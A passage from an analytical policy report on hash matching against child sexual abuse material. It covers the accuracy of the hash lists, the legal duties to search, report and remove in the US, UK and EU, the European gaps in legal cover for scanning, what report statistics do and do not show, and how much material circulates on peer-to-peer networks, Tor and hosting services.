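Outsiders cannot easily check a hash list. A hash does not show what the original file contained, and in most countries an independent researcher who obtained the file to check would be committing a crime. Critics therefore worry that an organisation could list a lawful image by mistake, or that a government could secretly add a political one. Every provider that used the list would then quickly start to remove the image.

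The IWF rejects this concern in *EU Failure on Child Safety*, saying that trusted organisations build the lists to strict standards and that a list can only confirm whether a file matches a known image of abuse. It adds that companies can use private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two parties find the items their lists have in common without revealing the rest. The last two points don't address the concern, because a wrongly listed file would still produce a match, and private set intersection protects users' data without showing whether an entry belongs on the list.

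The IWF's working practices are more reassuring. A five-person quality assurance team checks the assessors' work for accuracy and consistency, and reports to a different director from the rest of the hotline. The IWF also makes its own decisions about police material. In 2025 it assessed more than 600,000 files from the Child Abuse Image Database and judged a significant proportion of them non-criminal, either because they fell short of the legal threshold or because the assessors could not be sure that they showed a child. A police force that wanted to plant an image would therefore have to get it past assessors who often reject police files. However, the Home Office has funded both the assessment team and Image Intercept, so the IWF is not fully independent of government.

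The lists could also grow beyond illegal material more openly. In October 2025 the IWF began grading some images as "exploitative". The category includes sexualised pictures that fall short of the criminal threshold, and lawful pictures of a child whom other images show being abused. In just over two months its staff placed more than 72,000 images in the category, including some they had previously assessed as lawful. The grading began as an internal exercise, but the IWF intends to share the results with companies. Victims have good reason to want such pictures blocked, but providers that blocked them could no longer say that they match only against illegal files.

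The best outside evidence about a list's accuracy comes from an audit that NCMEC commissioned from Concentrix, a content moderation company. Concentrix (2024) described it as the first audit of any CSAM hash list. Between 16 October and 8 December 2023, nine moderators reviewed all 213,037 images and 325,885 videos behind NCMEC's list, with two independent reviews of each file. They found 99.99 per cent met the federal definition. Of the 59 exceptions, 50 did not meet the definition, five were cartoons, two were damaged videos and two showed people who might have been adults. NCMEC removed all 59 within five business days.

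Finding only one exception in about 9,000 files makes it unlikely that lawful images were planted on a large scale before the audit, but it is weaker evidence about borderline cases. The moderators completed more than a million reviews in eight weeks while spending 40 to 65 per cent of their working time on them. Assuming eight-hour days, they had about four to six seconds per review, enough to notice a political cartoon but hardly enough to estimate a teenager's age. They also knew that NCMEC had already approved every file, and in the Dutch experiment reviewers agreed more often when they could see earlier decisions.

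The audit covered the files but not the hashes, so it would have missed a hash added without a corresponding file. Nobody can tell how much of today's list it covered either, because the 12.1 million figure counts hashes and one file can have several. Human review after a match is another safeguard. If a planted entry led to a report, an analyst at NCMEC would probably see an unfamiliar file and recognise the mistake. A tool that only blocks uploads involves no such review, and the user whose picture failed to appear might be the only person to notice.

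## What does the law require providers to do?

Whether a provider has to compare uploads with a hash list depends on where it operates. A country can impose any of three duties without the others: to search for CSAM, to report it to the authorities, and to remove it. Before April 2026, a British service could delete an image without reporting it. According to Ofcom's *Duty to report child sexual exploitation and abuse (CSEA) content*, some did, so the police never heard about those images. An American provider must report the CSAM it finds but doesn't have to search for it.

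| | Search | Report | Remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | No duty | Yes, to NCMEC | Indirectly, because knowingly keeping CSAM is a crime |
| United Kingdom | In effect yes, for public content on many services | Yes, to the National Crime Agency or a foreign equivalent | Yes, quickly once aware |
| European Union | No duty, and searching private messages needs a special exception | Only where an offence threatens someone's life or safety | Yes once aware, or the provider risks liability |

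### United States

The main American reporting law is section 2258A of Title 18 of the US Code. It applies once a provider has "actual knowledge" of an apparent offence, whether from a hash match, a user's complaint or an employee who sees the file. The provider must then report to the CyberTipline as soon as reasonably possible. The statute leaves most of the report's contents to the provider's discretion, so a provider can comply and still give the police very little useful information.

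The same section explicitly does not require providers to monitor their users or to "affirmatively search, screen, or scan" for offences. Congress kept that exemption when it strengthened the rest of the section in the REPORT Act, which President Biden signed on 7 May 2024.

| | Before the REPORT Act | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Offences a provider must report | Those involving CSAM | Also child sex trafficking and enticing a child into sexual activity |
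| Maximum fine, first failure | $150,000 | $850,000, or $600,000 for providers with under 100 million monthly users |
| Maximum fine, later failures | $300,000 | $1 million, or $850,000 for those smaller providers |
| How long the provider must keep the reported data | 90 days | One year |

A provider pays these fines only if it fails to report "knowingly and willfully", and even the largest is a small sum for a company with billions of dollars in revenue. The longer retention period may matter more, because 90 days could easily run out before a detective applies for the user's data. The report must first go through NCMEC, and often through a second police force.

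Section 2258A does not require providers to remove CSAM, but under ordinary criminal law a company that knowingly left it on its servers, other than the copy it keeps for investigators, would risk prosecution for possessing or distributing it. Since 19 May 2026, the Take It Down Act of 2025 has also required platforms to act on removal requests from people, including children, whose intimate images appear without their consent. A platform has 48 hours to remove the image and must make reasonable efforts to remove any identical copies it knows of.

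The STOP CSAM Act, a bill the Senate Judiciary Committee approved in June 2025, would expose providers to more lawsuits from victims but would not require them to scan.

### Why an American order to search could backfire

Congress has a constitutional reason not to order providers to search users' files. The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches by the government but does not bind private companies. If a provider searches its users' files for its own reasons, the police may use what it finds. Under the Supreme Court's 1984 decision in *United States v. Jacobsen*, they may also repeat the provider's search without a warrant, as long as they go no further than the provider did.

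If the government requires a company to search, courts may treat the company as the government's agent. A legal duty to scan every mailbox could then make each scan a government search conducted without a warrant or any suspicion of the user. Defendants would ask judges to exclude evidence from those scans, and some offenders might go free.

Three appeals court decisions show how seriously judges take searches of this kind, although none of them concerned a law that compelled scanning.

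In *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), AOL's filter had matched one of four images attached to an email. AOL sent the whole email to NCMEC, where an analyst opened it and looked at all four attachments. The Tenth Circuit, in an opinion by Neil Gorsuch, now a Supreme Court justice, held that NCMEC was a governmental entity or at least acted as the government's agent. Federal law gives NCMEC powers and duties that no ordinary charity has. The analyst had also gone further than AOL, because opening the email and the three unmatched attachments could have revealed private facts that the hash match had not. Ackerman's conviction still survived a later appeal because the court found that the analyst had acted in good faith.

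*United States v. Wilson* (2021) went further, because every file the investigator opened had matched. Google's software flagged four images attached to Wilson's emails and reported them automatically. Nobody at Google or NCMEC looked at them before an investigator in San Diego opened them without a warrant. The Ninth Circuit ruled that the investigator's search exceeded Google's. Google knew only that the files matched and their category of abuse, whereas the investigator saw what was in the pictures. A Google employee had presumably viewed an identical image when adding it to the company's list, but the judges did not treat that as viewing Wilson's copy. They excluded the evidence and overturned the conviction.

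The Second Circuit sided with the Ninth in *United States v. Maher* (2024), where a state police investigator had opened a single file that Google had matched but not viewed. The court also rejected the argument that Maher had given up his privacy by accepting Google's terms of service, which warned that the company might review his content. Maher still lost because the investigator had reasonably believed the search was lawful.

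Other courts disagree. In *United States v. Miller* (2020), the Sixth Circuit allowed police to open a matched file without a warrant, reasoning that a match made it virtually certain what they would see. That argument is more convincing for cryptographic hashes than for perceptual ones, which are designed to match files that are not identical. In the Second and Ninth Circuits, police now have good reason to get a warrant before opening a file that nobody at the provider has viewed, and the match itself is strong evidence for a warrant. The provider can instead have an employee look at each match before reporting it, but this costs money and exposes the employee to the image.

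If opening one matched file can require a warrant, a law ordering companies to search everyone's mail would be much harder to defend. One of the two main arguments for such a law would be that a hash comparison resembles a drug dog's sniff. The Supreme Court ruled in *Illinois v. Caballes* (2005) that a sniff around a lawfully stopped car is not a search, because it reveals only the presence of something nobody may possess. But a program has to read a private file to compute its hash, and Gorsuch suggested in *Ackerman* that opening someone's email might count as a kind of trespass.

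The other argument is public safety. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989) the Supreme Court treated drug tests that railways carried out under federal rules as government searches, but upheld them because intoxicated crews could cause fatal accidents. Those tests were not mainly meant to prosecute anyone, whereas American law sends every discovery of CSAM towards the police. An order to scan private messages would therefore probably fail, or at least leave prosecutions in doubt for years. An order limited to public posts would be much more likely to survive, since people can hardly expect privacy in what they publish.

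### United Kingdom

Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 requires services to assess the risk of illegal content and use proportionate systems to counter it. Ofcom publishes codes of practice with suitable measures. Its *Draft Illegal content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services* calls these measures "recommended", but since 17 March 2025 providers have had to adopt the measures in the codes or use other effective ones, as IWF's *Online Safety Act* (2025) explains. A service that declines to use hash matching must be ready to show Ofcom that its alternative protects users.

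The first codes recommend hash matching for images and videos that users communicate publicly. A service's size and level of risk generally determine whether the recommendation applies, but IWF notes that it covers file-storage and file-sharing services of any size, because offenders can easily use them to spread CSAM widely. Services must remove illegal material quickly once they know about it.

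Ofcom has got some file-sharing services to adopt hash matching without a formal penalty. In April 2026 it raised concerns about one such service. The owner reassessed the risk and installed perceptual hash matching, and by September Ofcom had decided to take no further action, according to *UK Online Safety Act 2023*, the law firm Reed Smith's running record of the Act. Ofcom's *Enforcement programme into measures being taken by file-sharing and file-storage services* describes a second service that did the same after Ofcom learned that two sites under investigation were redirecting their users to it. The redirection is a good reason to cover small services, since users can move to an unprotected one within minutes.

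The British duty to report began on 7 April 2026. Services on which users share content must now report any child sexual exploitation they detect, including grooming, to the National Crime Agency. The duty applies to services of any size, however they learned of the material. A foreign provider has to report only content with a link to Britain, such as a British suspect or victim. Providers don't need to report the same content twice, so an American company that already reports everything relevant to NCMEC can continue as before. But it may have to report more than American law requires, because some content that is legal in the United States is criminal in Britain.

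Like its American counterpart, the British reporting duty does not require providers to search, but its penalties are much heavier. Ofcom can fine a provider up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and can ask a court to disrupt the provider's business. The same maximum fine applies to breaches of the Act's safety duties, which make hash matching hard to avoid.

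### The British measures of November 2026

On 16 November 2026 the government laid amendments to four codes before Parliament, together with a new code on proactive technology. Ofcom had proposed the measures in June 2025 and finalised them in its *Statement* on additional safety measures. They will take effect in February 2027 if Parliament approves them, according to *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules* (Martin, 2026).

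The first change extends hash matching for known material to pornography services on which users share content. The government's press release, *Crackdown on child sexual abuse material* (Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, 2026), announced "new laws" that "force porn sites" to use the technology. In his statement to Parliament, *Updates to Ofcom's Online Safety Codes of Practice* (2026), the minister responsible, Ian Murray, wrote more exactly that Ofcom "recommends" hash matching. In practice the difference is small, because few pornography sites are likely to have an alternative that works as well.

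The second change is technically more ambitious because large platforms will have to look for new material, although only in content that users share publicly. This requires software that can recognise what a picture shows, which Farid and the technology companies thought impossible in 2008. Ofcom now has "a high degree of confidence" in tools that detect CSAM images. It has less confidence in tools for other harms, and it dropped a plan to make platforms detect fraud automatically.

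Third, every platform that hosts content from users will have to permanently ban adults it discovers sharing CSAM or grooming children. Ofcom has allowed exceptions for victims and potentially for people who promptly report unwanted images. Without these exceptions, somebody could get an enemy banned by sending them an illegal picture. The bans also make a false match more harmful to the user, who until now might only have had an upload blocked.

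Section 121 of the Act also allows Ofcom to issue a "technology notice" ordering a provider to use accredited software to find CSAM, even in private messages. This power is closer to a direct legal order to search than the codes are, but Ofcom has not yet used it. The software must first meet government accuracy standards, which came into force only in September 2026, and by mid-November Ofcom had not announced any accredited tools. Ofcom has also said that the Act gives it no power over users' devices, so it is unclear how a notice could apply to a service with end-to-end encryption.

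### European Union

American constitutional law restrains the government but leaves companies free to scan, whereas European privacy law restrains companies too. The ePrivacy Directive of 2002 protects the confidentiality of communications, and since December 2020 it has covered messaging apps and web-based email as well as telephone companies. A provider that compares the pictures in its users' messages with a hash list needs an exception in the law, because it is examining private communications without the users' consent, even if no employee sees them.

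In 2021 the EU created a temporary exception to the ePrivacy Directive's confidentiality rules, which protect private communications but not public posts. The exception let providers scan messages voluntarily while governments and the European Parliament negotiated a permanent law, and the EU extended it in 2024.

The extension was due to expire on 3 April 2026, and the European Commission proposed another. On 11 March the Parliament backed a shorter one, until August 2027, with a narrower scope. The Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, could not agree on a compromise. On 26 March members of the Parliament rejected the Commission's proposal by 311 votes to 228, with 92 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Child sexual abuse online* (2026). Most of the Parliament had wanted some form of exception two weeks earlier, so the vote was more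 a rejection of the proposal's terms than of scanning itself.

The exception lapsed after 3 April. *An Uncertain Path Forward* (2026), a briefing the law firm Freshfields wrote the day before, warned providers that they would face "significant legal uncertainty" if they kept scanning messages. It predicted that some might stop, and noted that reports had fallen sharply during a similar gap that began in late 2020. American law still required a company operating in both America and Europe to report any CSAM it found in a European user's messages, even though European law no longer clearly allowed the company to scan for it.

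The gap lasted almost four months. In July, national governments adopted a new temporary exception, Regulation (EU) 2026/1881, which took effect on 31 July and runs until 3 April 2028. Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026) reported that the exception still did not cover apps with end-to-end encryption, such as WhatsApp and Signal. Rudl's *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins* (2026), an article for the German digital rights site Netzpolitik, attributes the revival to a procedural trick.

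### The permanent European law

The Commission proposed the permanent regulation in May 2022. Its draft would have let authorities order providers to scan private messages, including encrypted ones. The Parliament and the Council have both since rejected scanning end-to-end encrypted messages, so the remaining dispute is about messages that providers can already read.

The Parliament wants authorities to be able to issue mandatory detection orders, even though it has worried more than the Council about privacy. It would accept compulsion in return for narrower searches, because an order can name particular users or groups, while voluntary scanning can cover every user of a service. It also wants to limit providers' own searches to known material in the database of a planned EU Centre, and to make connection to that database a condition of searching. The Council wants no mandatory orders and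 would make voluntary scanning permanent, with a review within three years of whether compulsion is necessary and feasible.

The Council objects to narrow searches because they might find less. According to Rudl, it insists that the amount of CSAM detected must not fall below what voluntary scanning finds today. The concern is reasonable, because hash matching works by checking very large numbers of files from people whom nobody suspects. Restricting it to suspects would make it a different kind of tool, closer to a wiretap.

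The sixth round of talks between the Parliament, the Council and the Commission, on 29 September 2026, did not settle the matter. Ireland, then chairing the Council, had suggested tying all scanning of private content to "search plans", in which a provider would apparently describe its technology and its safeguards against errors. Searches could then target specific parts of a service or, where possible, individual users. The German government's negotiators were unsure what a search plan was, and they had opposed the idea before the meeting.

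The negotiators agreed on the tasks of the EU Centre. There is also little dispute that the Centre may search publicly accessible content itself, for known and new material. The negotiators have not decided whether authorities can order providers to scan, which services an order could cover, or whether a court would have to issue it.

Under the Council's version, providers would have to assess how offenders might misuse their services and take steps to reduce the risk. They would also have to report suspected abuse to the Centre, which would give the EU a general reporting duty like the American one. National authorities could order removal, and fines could reach 6 per cent of annual worldwide turnover. The negotiators ended the September round without setting a date for the next one. Unless they agree on a permanent law or another extension, the legal basis for scanning messages will lapse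 again after 3 April 2028.

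## What does the regime achieve on mainstream platforms?

Both sides in the European dispute base their arguments on what scanning achieves, but much of that has not been measured. Hash matching on mainstream platforms might reduce how often people see known images, reduce the number of copies, or get copies removed sooner. It might also help the police catch offenders and find children. The table shows how each aim could be measured and what data are public.

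| Aim | What would measure it | What is public |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer views | How often users see known files, year by year | Almost nothing |
| Fewer copies | How many known files people try to upload, caught or not | Repeats among the files that providers report |
| Faster removal | Time from upload to removal | Average time after a notice from NCMEC |
| Offenders caught | Convictions that began with a report | Rough estimates of arrests, and some national case counts |
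| Children found | Children whom police identified because of a report | No reliable rate per report |

Reports are far easier to count than any of these, so campaigners and politicians tend to use them as a substitute for all five.

### Millions of repeats

The images and videos that providers reported in 2025 give the best evidence on copies. In the table, the number of repeats is the total number of files minus the number of unique files.

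| | Reported | Unique | Repeats | Repeats as a share | Average appearances per file |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 29.4 million | 13.9 million | 15.5 million | 53% | 2.1 |
| Videos | 26.3 million | 7.3 million | 19.0 million | 72% | 3.6 |
| Both | 55.7 million | 21.2 million | 34.5 million | 62% | 2.6 |

These figures probably understate how much of the traffic is old, because an image reported once in 2025 seems to count as unique even if NCMEC had received it many times before. NCMEC received 21.2 million unique images and videos during the year and labelled 14.6 million files. Either many of the rest matched files already in its systems, or staff had not yet labelled them.

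The repeats are a sign that detection is working. A file enters these statistics only when someone detects it, and hash matching is the obvious way to detect the same file repeatedly. Each detection also gave the provider a chance to remove the copy before more people saw it.

The matches show that sixteen years after Microsoft donated PhotoDNA, people still had known abuse images and were still trying to store or send them. When a provider finds a match, it removes the copy on its server, but the uploader keeps their own copy unless the police seize the device.

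Known images can keep circulating for many years. Images of one child have appeared 1.4 million times in submissions to NCMEC, an average over 20 years of 70,000 a year, or about 190 a day. The yearly numbers surely varied, since PhotoDNA did not exist for the first few years and few companies used it at first. Some of the growth in such a count comes from providers starting to look. But the images are clearly still circulating, even though they must be among the easiest in the world to recognise.

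Whether fewer people now try to share them is unknown, because the number of reports depends on two things at once. In symbols,

R = N × p,

where R is the number of known files that providers report, N the number that people try to upload and p the share that providers catch. Suppose that people try to upload 1,000 known files in one year and providers catch half of them, which gives 500 reports. A few years later people try only 600 times, but better matching catches 90 per cent, which gives 540. Reports have risen by 8 per cent while attempts have fallen by 40 per cent, and the number of files that slip through has dropped from 500 to 60. With only R to go on, an outsider could easily conclude that the problem was getting worse.

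### Why the totals rise and fall

NCMEC's annual totals more than doubled between 2019 and 2023, then fell by 43 per cent in a single year.

| Year | Reports to the CyberTipline |
|---|---|
| 2019 | 16.9 million |
| 2020 | 21.7 million |
| 2021 | 29.3 million |
| 2022 | 32.0 million |
| 2023 | 36.2 million |
| 2024 | 20.5 million |
| 2025 | 21.3 million |

More than half of the fall in reports in 2024 came from a change in counting. NCMEC began to let providers bundle reports, so one report can cover a picture that many users shared in a short time. The 20.5 million reports of 2024 covered 29.2 million separate incidents, so bundling explains 8.7 million of the 15.7 million drop. The other 7 million were incidents that providers no longer reported, in the year after Meta began to encrypt Messenger by default.

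The REPORT Act's new duties, by contrast, have increased the totals. According to NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026), online platforms made 8,480 reports of child sex trafficking in 2023 and 105,877 in 2025. NCMEC attributes this twelvefold increase to the new law, so it is not evidence that trafficking itself grew that much. Reports of online enticement, in which an adult contacts a child for sexual purposes, rose by 158 per cent in 2025 to 1.4 million.

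The total number of reports rose by only 800,000 in 2025, even though enticement added about 860,000 and Amazon's AI business sent another 1.1 million about suspected CSAM in training data. Reports of everything else, including ordinary matches against known files, must therefore have fallen by about a million.

The number of files has not grown much either. In 2020 the CyberTipline received close to 70 million images and videos, according to an NCMEC executive quoted in PPC Land's *Google lost EU legal cover to scan for child abuse images*. In 2025 it received 61.8 million files of all kinds. These counts are not good evidence that less CSAM now circulates, because a provider that encrypts its messages can no longer see what they contain.

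NCMEC's *Data Insights* cautions that its figures show only the level of reporting. They do not measure how common a crime is, how many children suffer abuse, how many CSAM files exist online or how many cases the police open. They also do not reliably show how much exploitation takes place on a particular platform or in a particular country.

The number of reports a company makes depends partly on whether it looks for CSAM. In 2023 Facebook made 17.8 million reports, Google almost 1.5 million and Apple 267. Apple's customers store enormous numbers of photographs, and there is no reason to think that they are thousands of times more law-abiding than Google's. Apple made so few reports because it had chosen not to scan those photographs for CSAM.

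More than 2,000 companies have registered to send reports to the CyberTipline, but just over 300 sent any in 2025, and five sent more than three quarters of the total. Some of the companies that sent none may have had nothing to report, while others presumably do not look for abuse imagery. The regime's results on mainstream platforms therefore depend largely on what a handful of large companies choose to do, and a change of policy at one of them can alter the worldwide number of reports by millions.

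### How quickly copies come down

A provider that matches files on upload can block a known image before anyone sees it. The regime should be most effective here, but there is very little data on such blocking. A blocked upload to a public page might have reached thousands of people and a blocked private message perhaps one, but both count equally in report totals.

In slower cases, removal comes an average of 2.6 days after a notice from NCMEC. That figure covers more than confirmed CSAM, because NCMEC also sends notices about lawful but exploitative pictures of identified victims, and about comments that are predatory or reveal a victim's personal details. Companies decide under their own terms of service whether to remove this material. The average presumably leaves out content that stayed up, since NCMEC publishes separate lists of notices that led to removal and those that did not.

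An average of 2.6 days is quick for an organisation that has to write to hundreds of companies, but it is long enough for people who see the image to save it, and saved copies can reappear elsewhere. The average is also weak evidence of how fast companies deal with images they find themselves, because NCMEC sends fewer than one notice for every hundred reports it receives.

Young people can ask for help before a reviewer has confirmed the image. NCMEC's Take It Down service, which is separate from the American law of the same name, creates a hash of a nude or sexual image taken before the person was 18 and shares it with participating platforms. In 2025 it received more than 130,000 requests covering more than 273,000 images and videos. These figures measure requests, not removals. The hash can only match an image that reaches a participating platform.

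### The first European gap

Europe has twice withdrawn the clear legal basis for scanning private messages and later restored it. These gaps are the nearest thing to an experiment on the regime, because they made scanning legally riskier for providers without changing offenders' motives.

The first began in December 2020. According to the IWF, reports about EU-based accounts fell by 58 per cent in 18 weeks. NCMEC's *Driving Advocacy with Data & Insights* also puts the fall at about 58 per cent and says it lasted until the exception came into force. Thorn's *A new child safety gap in Europe and why it matters everywhere* applies the same percentage to files over a single year, so what the figure describes seems to have changed a little as campaigners repeated it.

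The fall was that large even though many companies, according to Thorn, kept scanning. Google and Microsoft were among them, but Facebook, by far the largest source of reports, switched off its scanning of private messages in the EU. The first gap therefore shows how much detection in Europe depended on how one company interpreted the law.

The fall in reports when Facebook stopped looking does not show whether abuse fell or rose. The IWF is right that "a fall in reports does not mean a fall in abuse", since offenders had no reason to stop sending files. Likewise, more reports do not by themselves mean that the regime is protecting more children. To learn whether it is, researchers would need to know how many investigations never began because of the missing reports, and how many children those investigations would have found. Nobody seems to have published either number.

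The BKA, Germany's federal criminal police, received 55,635 reports from NCMEC in 2020 and 78,601 in 2021, a rise of 41 per cent even though the gap lasted into the summer of 2021. The fall of 58 per cent could still be real, because the annual total includes five months after the exception took effect and worldwide reports were growing fast. A steep drop over a few months can disappear from annual statistics. The German total then climbed to 136,437 in 2022, 180,287 in 2023 and 205,728 in 2024.

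### The gap of 2026

When the exception lapsed again on 3 April 2026, authorities expected a repeat. The BKA had warned of a "drastic" decline in tips. Europol, the EU's police agency, had processed 1.1 million NCMEC reports for 24 countries in 2025 and feared serious damage to investigations, according to Agence Europe's *Europol fears a sharp slowdown in investigations into online child sexual abuse*.

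This time the largest companies did not stop. Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snap called the lapse an "irresponsible failure" in a joint statement, Google's *Reaffirming commitment to child safety*, and promised to continue their voluntary action on private messages. Meister (2026) explains in *Weiterhin massenhaft Hinweise auf Kindesmissbrauch* that the companies relied on other legal grounds, such as the EU's Digital Services Act and their own terms of service.

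In Germany, reports then fell only slightly. The BKA told Meister that the numbers regularly fluctuate widely and that it could not yet establish a specific link to the end of the exception. The Bundestag's *Schriftliche Fragen* (2026), a collection of the German government's written answers to members of parliament, lists 91,242 reports from NCMEC between January and May. That is about 604 a day, compared with 562 a day in 2024.

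The five-month total covers three months before the lapse and two after it, but it still allows a rough upper limit on the fall. Meister writes that the BKA was still receiving more than 500 reports a day. If the rate in April and May was just above 500, those two months produced about 30,500 reports, and the first three months must have averaged 675 a day. The fall would then have been about 26 per cent, less than half the fall across the EU in 2021. Any higher rate in April and May would mean a smaller fall.

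These figures are hard to reconcile with the most alarming political claim about the gap. *Immediate restoration of child protection online is essential*, a statement by the centre-right EPP Group in the European Parliament, puts the loss at up to 55,000 reports a day. That would be nearly all of the roughly 58,000 reports a day that the CyberTipline received from the entire world in 2025, and far more than the roughly 3,000 a day that Europol handled for its 24 countries.

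Meister, whose outlet campaigns against the scanning law, goes too far in drawing the opposite lesson, that Europe does not need the law because the reports kept coming. Four rich companies were willing to take a legal risk for a few months while politicians negotiated a replacement, but they might have been less willing if a court had ruled against them or the gap had lasted for years. Smaller companies may have stopped scanning without much effect on the German total. Reports may also have fallen little or not at all because providers could always legally scan public posts, and because some of the reports that reached Germany in April probably concerned earlier uploads.

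Across the two gaps, the number of reports depended more on whether the biggest reporter kept scanning than on the law. Reports collapsed when it stopped and held up fairly well when it continued. Nobody measured how many known files changed hands during either gap.

### What the police get from the reports

A report is useful to the police if it leads them to a person. For *The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* (Grossman, Pfefferkorn et al., 2024), Stanford Internet Observatory researchers interviewed 66 people, including police officers and staff at platforms and NCMEC. Officers said they received more reports than they could investigate and had little basis for choosing among them. Two reports might each concern one uploaded image and look equally important, even though only one of the uploaders was abusing a child. The researchers blamed much of this on platforms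 that left out essential information and on NCMEC's difficulty in upgrading its technology.

The same study cites estimates that roughly 5 to 8 per cent of reports in the United States lead to an arrest. These estimates cannot apply to all reports, and make more sense as a share of those that detectives investigate. More than two million reports concerned users in the United States in 2025, so even a 5 per cent rate would mean at least 100,000 arrests. The country's specialist task forces made about 12,600 arrests in the 2024 fiscal year.

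More than 10 per cent of industry reports in 2025, over two million, did not contain enough information for NCMEC to work out where the offence took place. About half of these may have come from Amazon's AI business, whose 1.1 million reports contained nothing that the police could act on. NCMEC names 12 companies that each made at least 100 reports and left out the necessary information in more than half of them. They include Zoom, Grindr, Box and Elon Musk's xAI. NCMEC noticed considerable improvements from Amazon, Grindr and xAI in early 2026, which may have been due to public criticism or private pressure.

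Germany publishes unusually detailed figures on what happens to these reports. In 2024, according to BMI, BKA and UBSKM's *Bundeslagebild Sexualdelikte gegen Kinder und Jugendliche 2024* (2025), 106,353 of the 205,728 reports from NCMEC, or 52 per cent, were relevant under German criminal law. In the first five months of 2026 the share was about 60 per cent. American companies report under American law, which now requires them to report some conduct that doesn't involve an illegal image, and even a correctly matched picture can be lawful in Germany. Critics who call the remaining reports false are therefore using a misleading term.

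The relevant half of the reports leads to a much smaller number of cases for local police. heise online's *Sexual abuse* reports that the BKA passed cases to the authorities in the German states about 16,000 times in 2024. The number is probably lower partly because several reports about the same person were combined, and partly because the police could not trace some users. The BKA's president, Holger Münch, said that 75 per cent of leads result in an identified suspect, and that requiring internet companies to keep IP address records for three months could raise this to 95 per cent. If he was counting every relevant report as a lead, there would have been about 80,000 identifications, five times the number of cases passed on, so either he meant a smaller group or many reports concerned the same people.

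Police may depend heavily on reports even when most reports lead nowhere. *Übergangsregelung zu Darstellungen sexuellen Kindesmissbrauchs*, a press release by the Christian Democrat politician Verena Mertens, says that about eight in ten investigations into child sexual abuse begin with tips from online platforms. That seems high for abuse in general, much of which comes to light offline, but it is plausible for investigations into images. The share of investigations that begin with tips does not show how many cases a thousand extra reports would produce, which a government needs to know when it decides whether to require more scanning.

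Finding children is the hardest result to trace back to hash matching. A match on an old image identifies a victim whom the police may have rescued years ago. It can still lead them to another child if they search the uploader's home and discover new abuse, but the CyberTipline's published figures do not cover that stage of a case. The closest figure is the share of reports that NCMEC marked as urgent, about one in 400 in 2025. More than 800 enticement reports described an offender who had travelled to meet a child, but a list of known images could not have flagged those conversations.

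## What does the regime miss?

Hash matching misses known files where nobody compares uploads with a list, as in end-to-end encrypted messages, on networks that have no provider, and on the servers of companies that decline to check. It also misses new files, even when a provider checks every upload, because somebody must find and confirm a picture before its hash can go on a list.

### Peer-to-peer networks

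On a peer-to-peer network, users' computers send files directly to one another. No company stores the files, so no company can check uploads or act on removal notices. Investigators can still find known files fairly easily, because the software generally identifies files by their cryptographic hashes. They can search for hashes from earlier cases and record which internet addresses offer those files.

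Brian Levine, a computer scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, has worked with colleagues on tools that let police do this, and has used the resulting records for research. The published measurements are more than a decade old. *Measurement and Analysis of Child Pornography Trafficking on P2P Networks* analysed a year of police observations on two networks to find ways to make the most files unavailable by taking the fewest computers offline. In *Measuring a year of child pornography trafficking by US computers*, Wolak, Liberatore and Levine (2014) followed American computers on one network and warned that their figures were lower bounds.

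The broadest study, *Characterization of Contact Offenders and Child Exploitation Material Trafficking* (Bissias, Levine and colleagues, 2016), covered five networks from mid-2011 to the end of 2014. It estimated that about 840,000 unique installations of file-sharing programs had recently been sharing CSAM. File-sharing habits have changed a great deal since then, so the estimate can't be applied to the present.

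The finding about persistence is probably less outdated. On BitTorrent, a widely used file-sharing system, the survival rate of the material was close to 100 per cent. A file remains available as long as one user keeps sharing it, so arresting one person who shares a popular file may not affect its availability.

Arrests can still protect children. Among arrested BitTorrent users, 29 per cent of those sharing the most severe material had also committed contact offences against children, compared with 15 per cent of those sharing the least severe. Users who were not arrested may differ. Even so, the rates give detectives some basis for choosing between cases, which American officers told the Stanford researchers they lacked.

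### Tor and the ordinary web

Tor is free software that hides the location of users and websites by passing their traffic through volunteers' servers. A hotline usually cannot tell which company hosts an onion service, a site that exists only inside the Tor network. *Investigating child sexual abuse material availability, searches, and users* examined 176,683 onion domains between 2018 and 2023 and found that a fifth of them shared CSAM. It also analysed 110 million search sessions on one Tor search engine and found that 11.1 per cent sought such material. One operator can run the same site at many onion addresses, so the count of domains probably exaggerates the number of separate sites.

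Most of the abuse files that Tor users share are stored on the ordinary web. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *CSAM distribution on Tor is not inevitable* reports that since 2017 the centre has found 2.85 million images and videos directly on 44,336 onion services. Over the same period it found more than 29.9 million confirmed or suspected files on the ordinary web that were linked from onion services. That is about ten times as many, and they were on the servers of hosting companies that could have checked them.

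The centre also wants action from the Tor Project, the American organisation that develops the software. In 2024 it sent the organisation a series of notices, and in the last it counted 885,501 files on 30,536 onion services over about six weeks. The centre argues that the Tor Project has intervened before when the network was under threat and could do so again. But it does not specify a change that would remove abuse imagery without weakening other users' anonymity.

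The IWF can rarely get anything removed from Tor either. IWF's *Commercial Dark Web URL Analysis* records 705 Tor addresses that distributed CSAM in 2025, up from 531 in 2024. The IWF's assessors still hash the images they find, so mainstream platforms can block uploads of a picture even if it remains on an onion service for years.

### Quick removals and returning files

Much of the material on the ordinary web is hosted in countries with strong legal systems. According to the IWF, EU member states hosted 63 per cent of the webpages it acted on in 2025. That figure reflects where hosting companies have their servers and is weak evidence of where the uploaders live.

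The best evidence on how hosts behave comes from Project Arachnid, a web crawler that the Canadian centre launched in 2017. It visits pages that have carried CSAM before and compares their images with a database of known hashes. When it finds a match on the ordinary web, it automatically sends a removal notice to the site or its host. It checks again every 24 hours and sends further notices until the file is gone. According to the centre's *Disrupting the worldwide spread of child sexual abuse material*, Arachnid had acted on nearly 50 million images and videos and sent notices to more than 1,500 providers by its eighth anniversary.

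The most detailed results are in the Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *Project Arachnid* (2021), which covers 2018 to 2020. Its figures include some lawful but harmful pictures of children as well as CSAM.

| | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time from notice to removal | 5 days | 1 day | 1 day |
| Time by which 90% of files had gone | 161 days | 26 days | 38 days |
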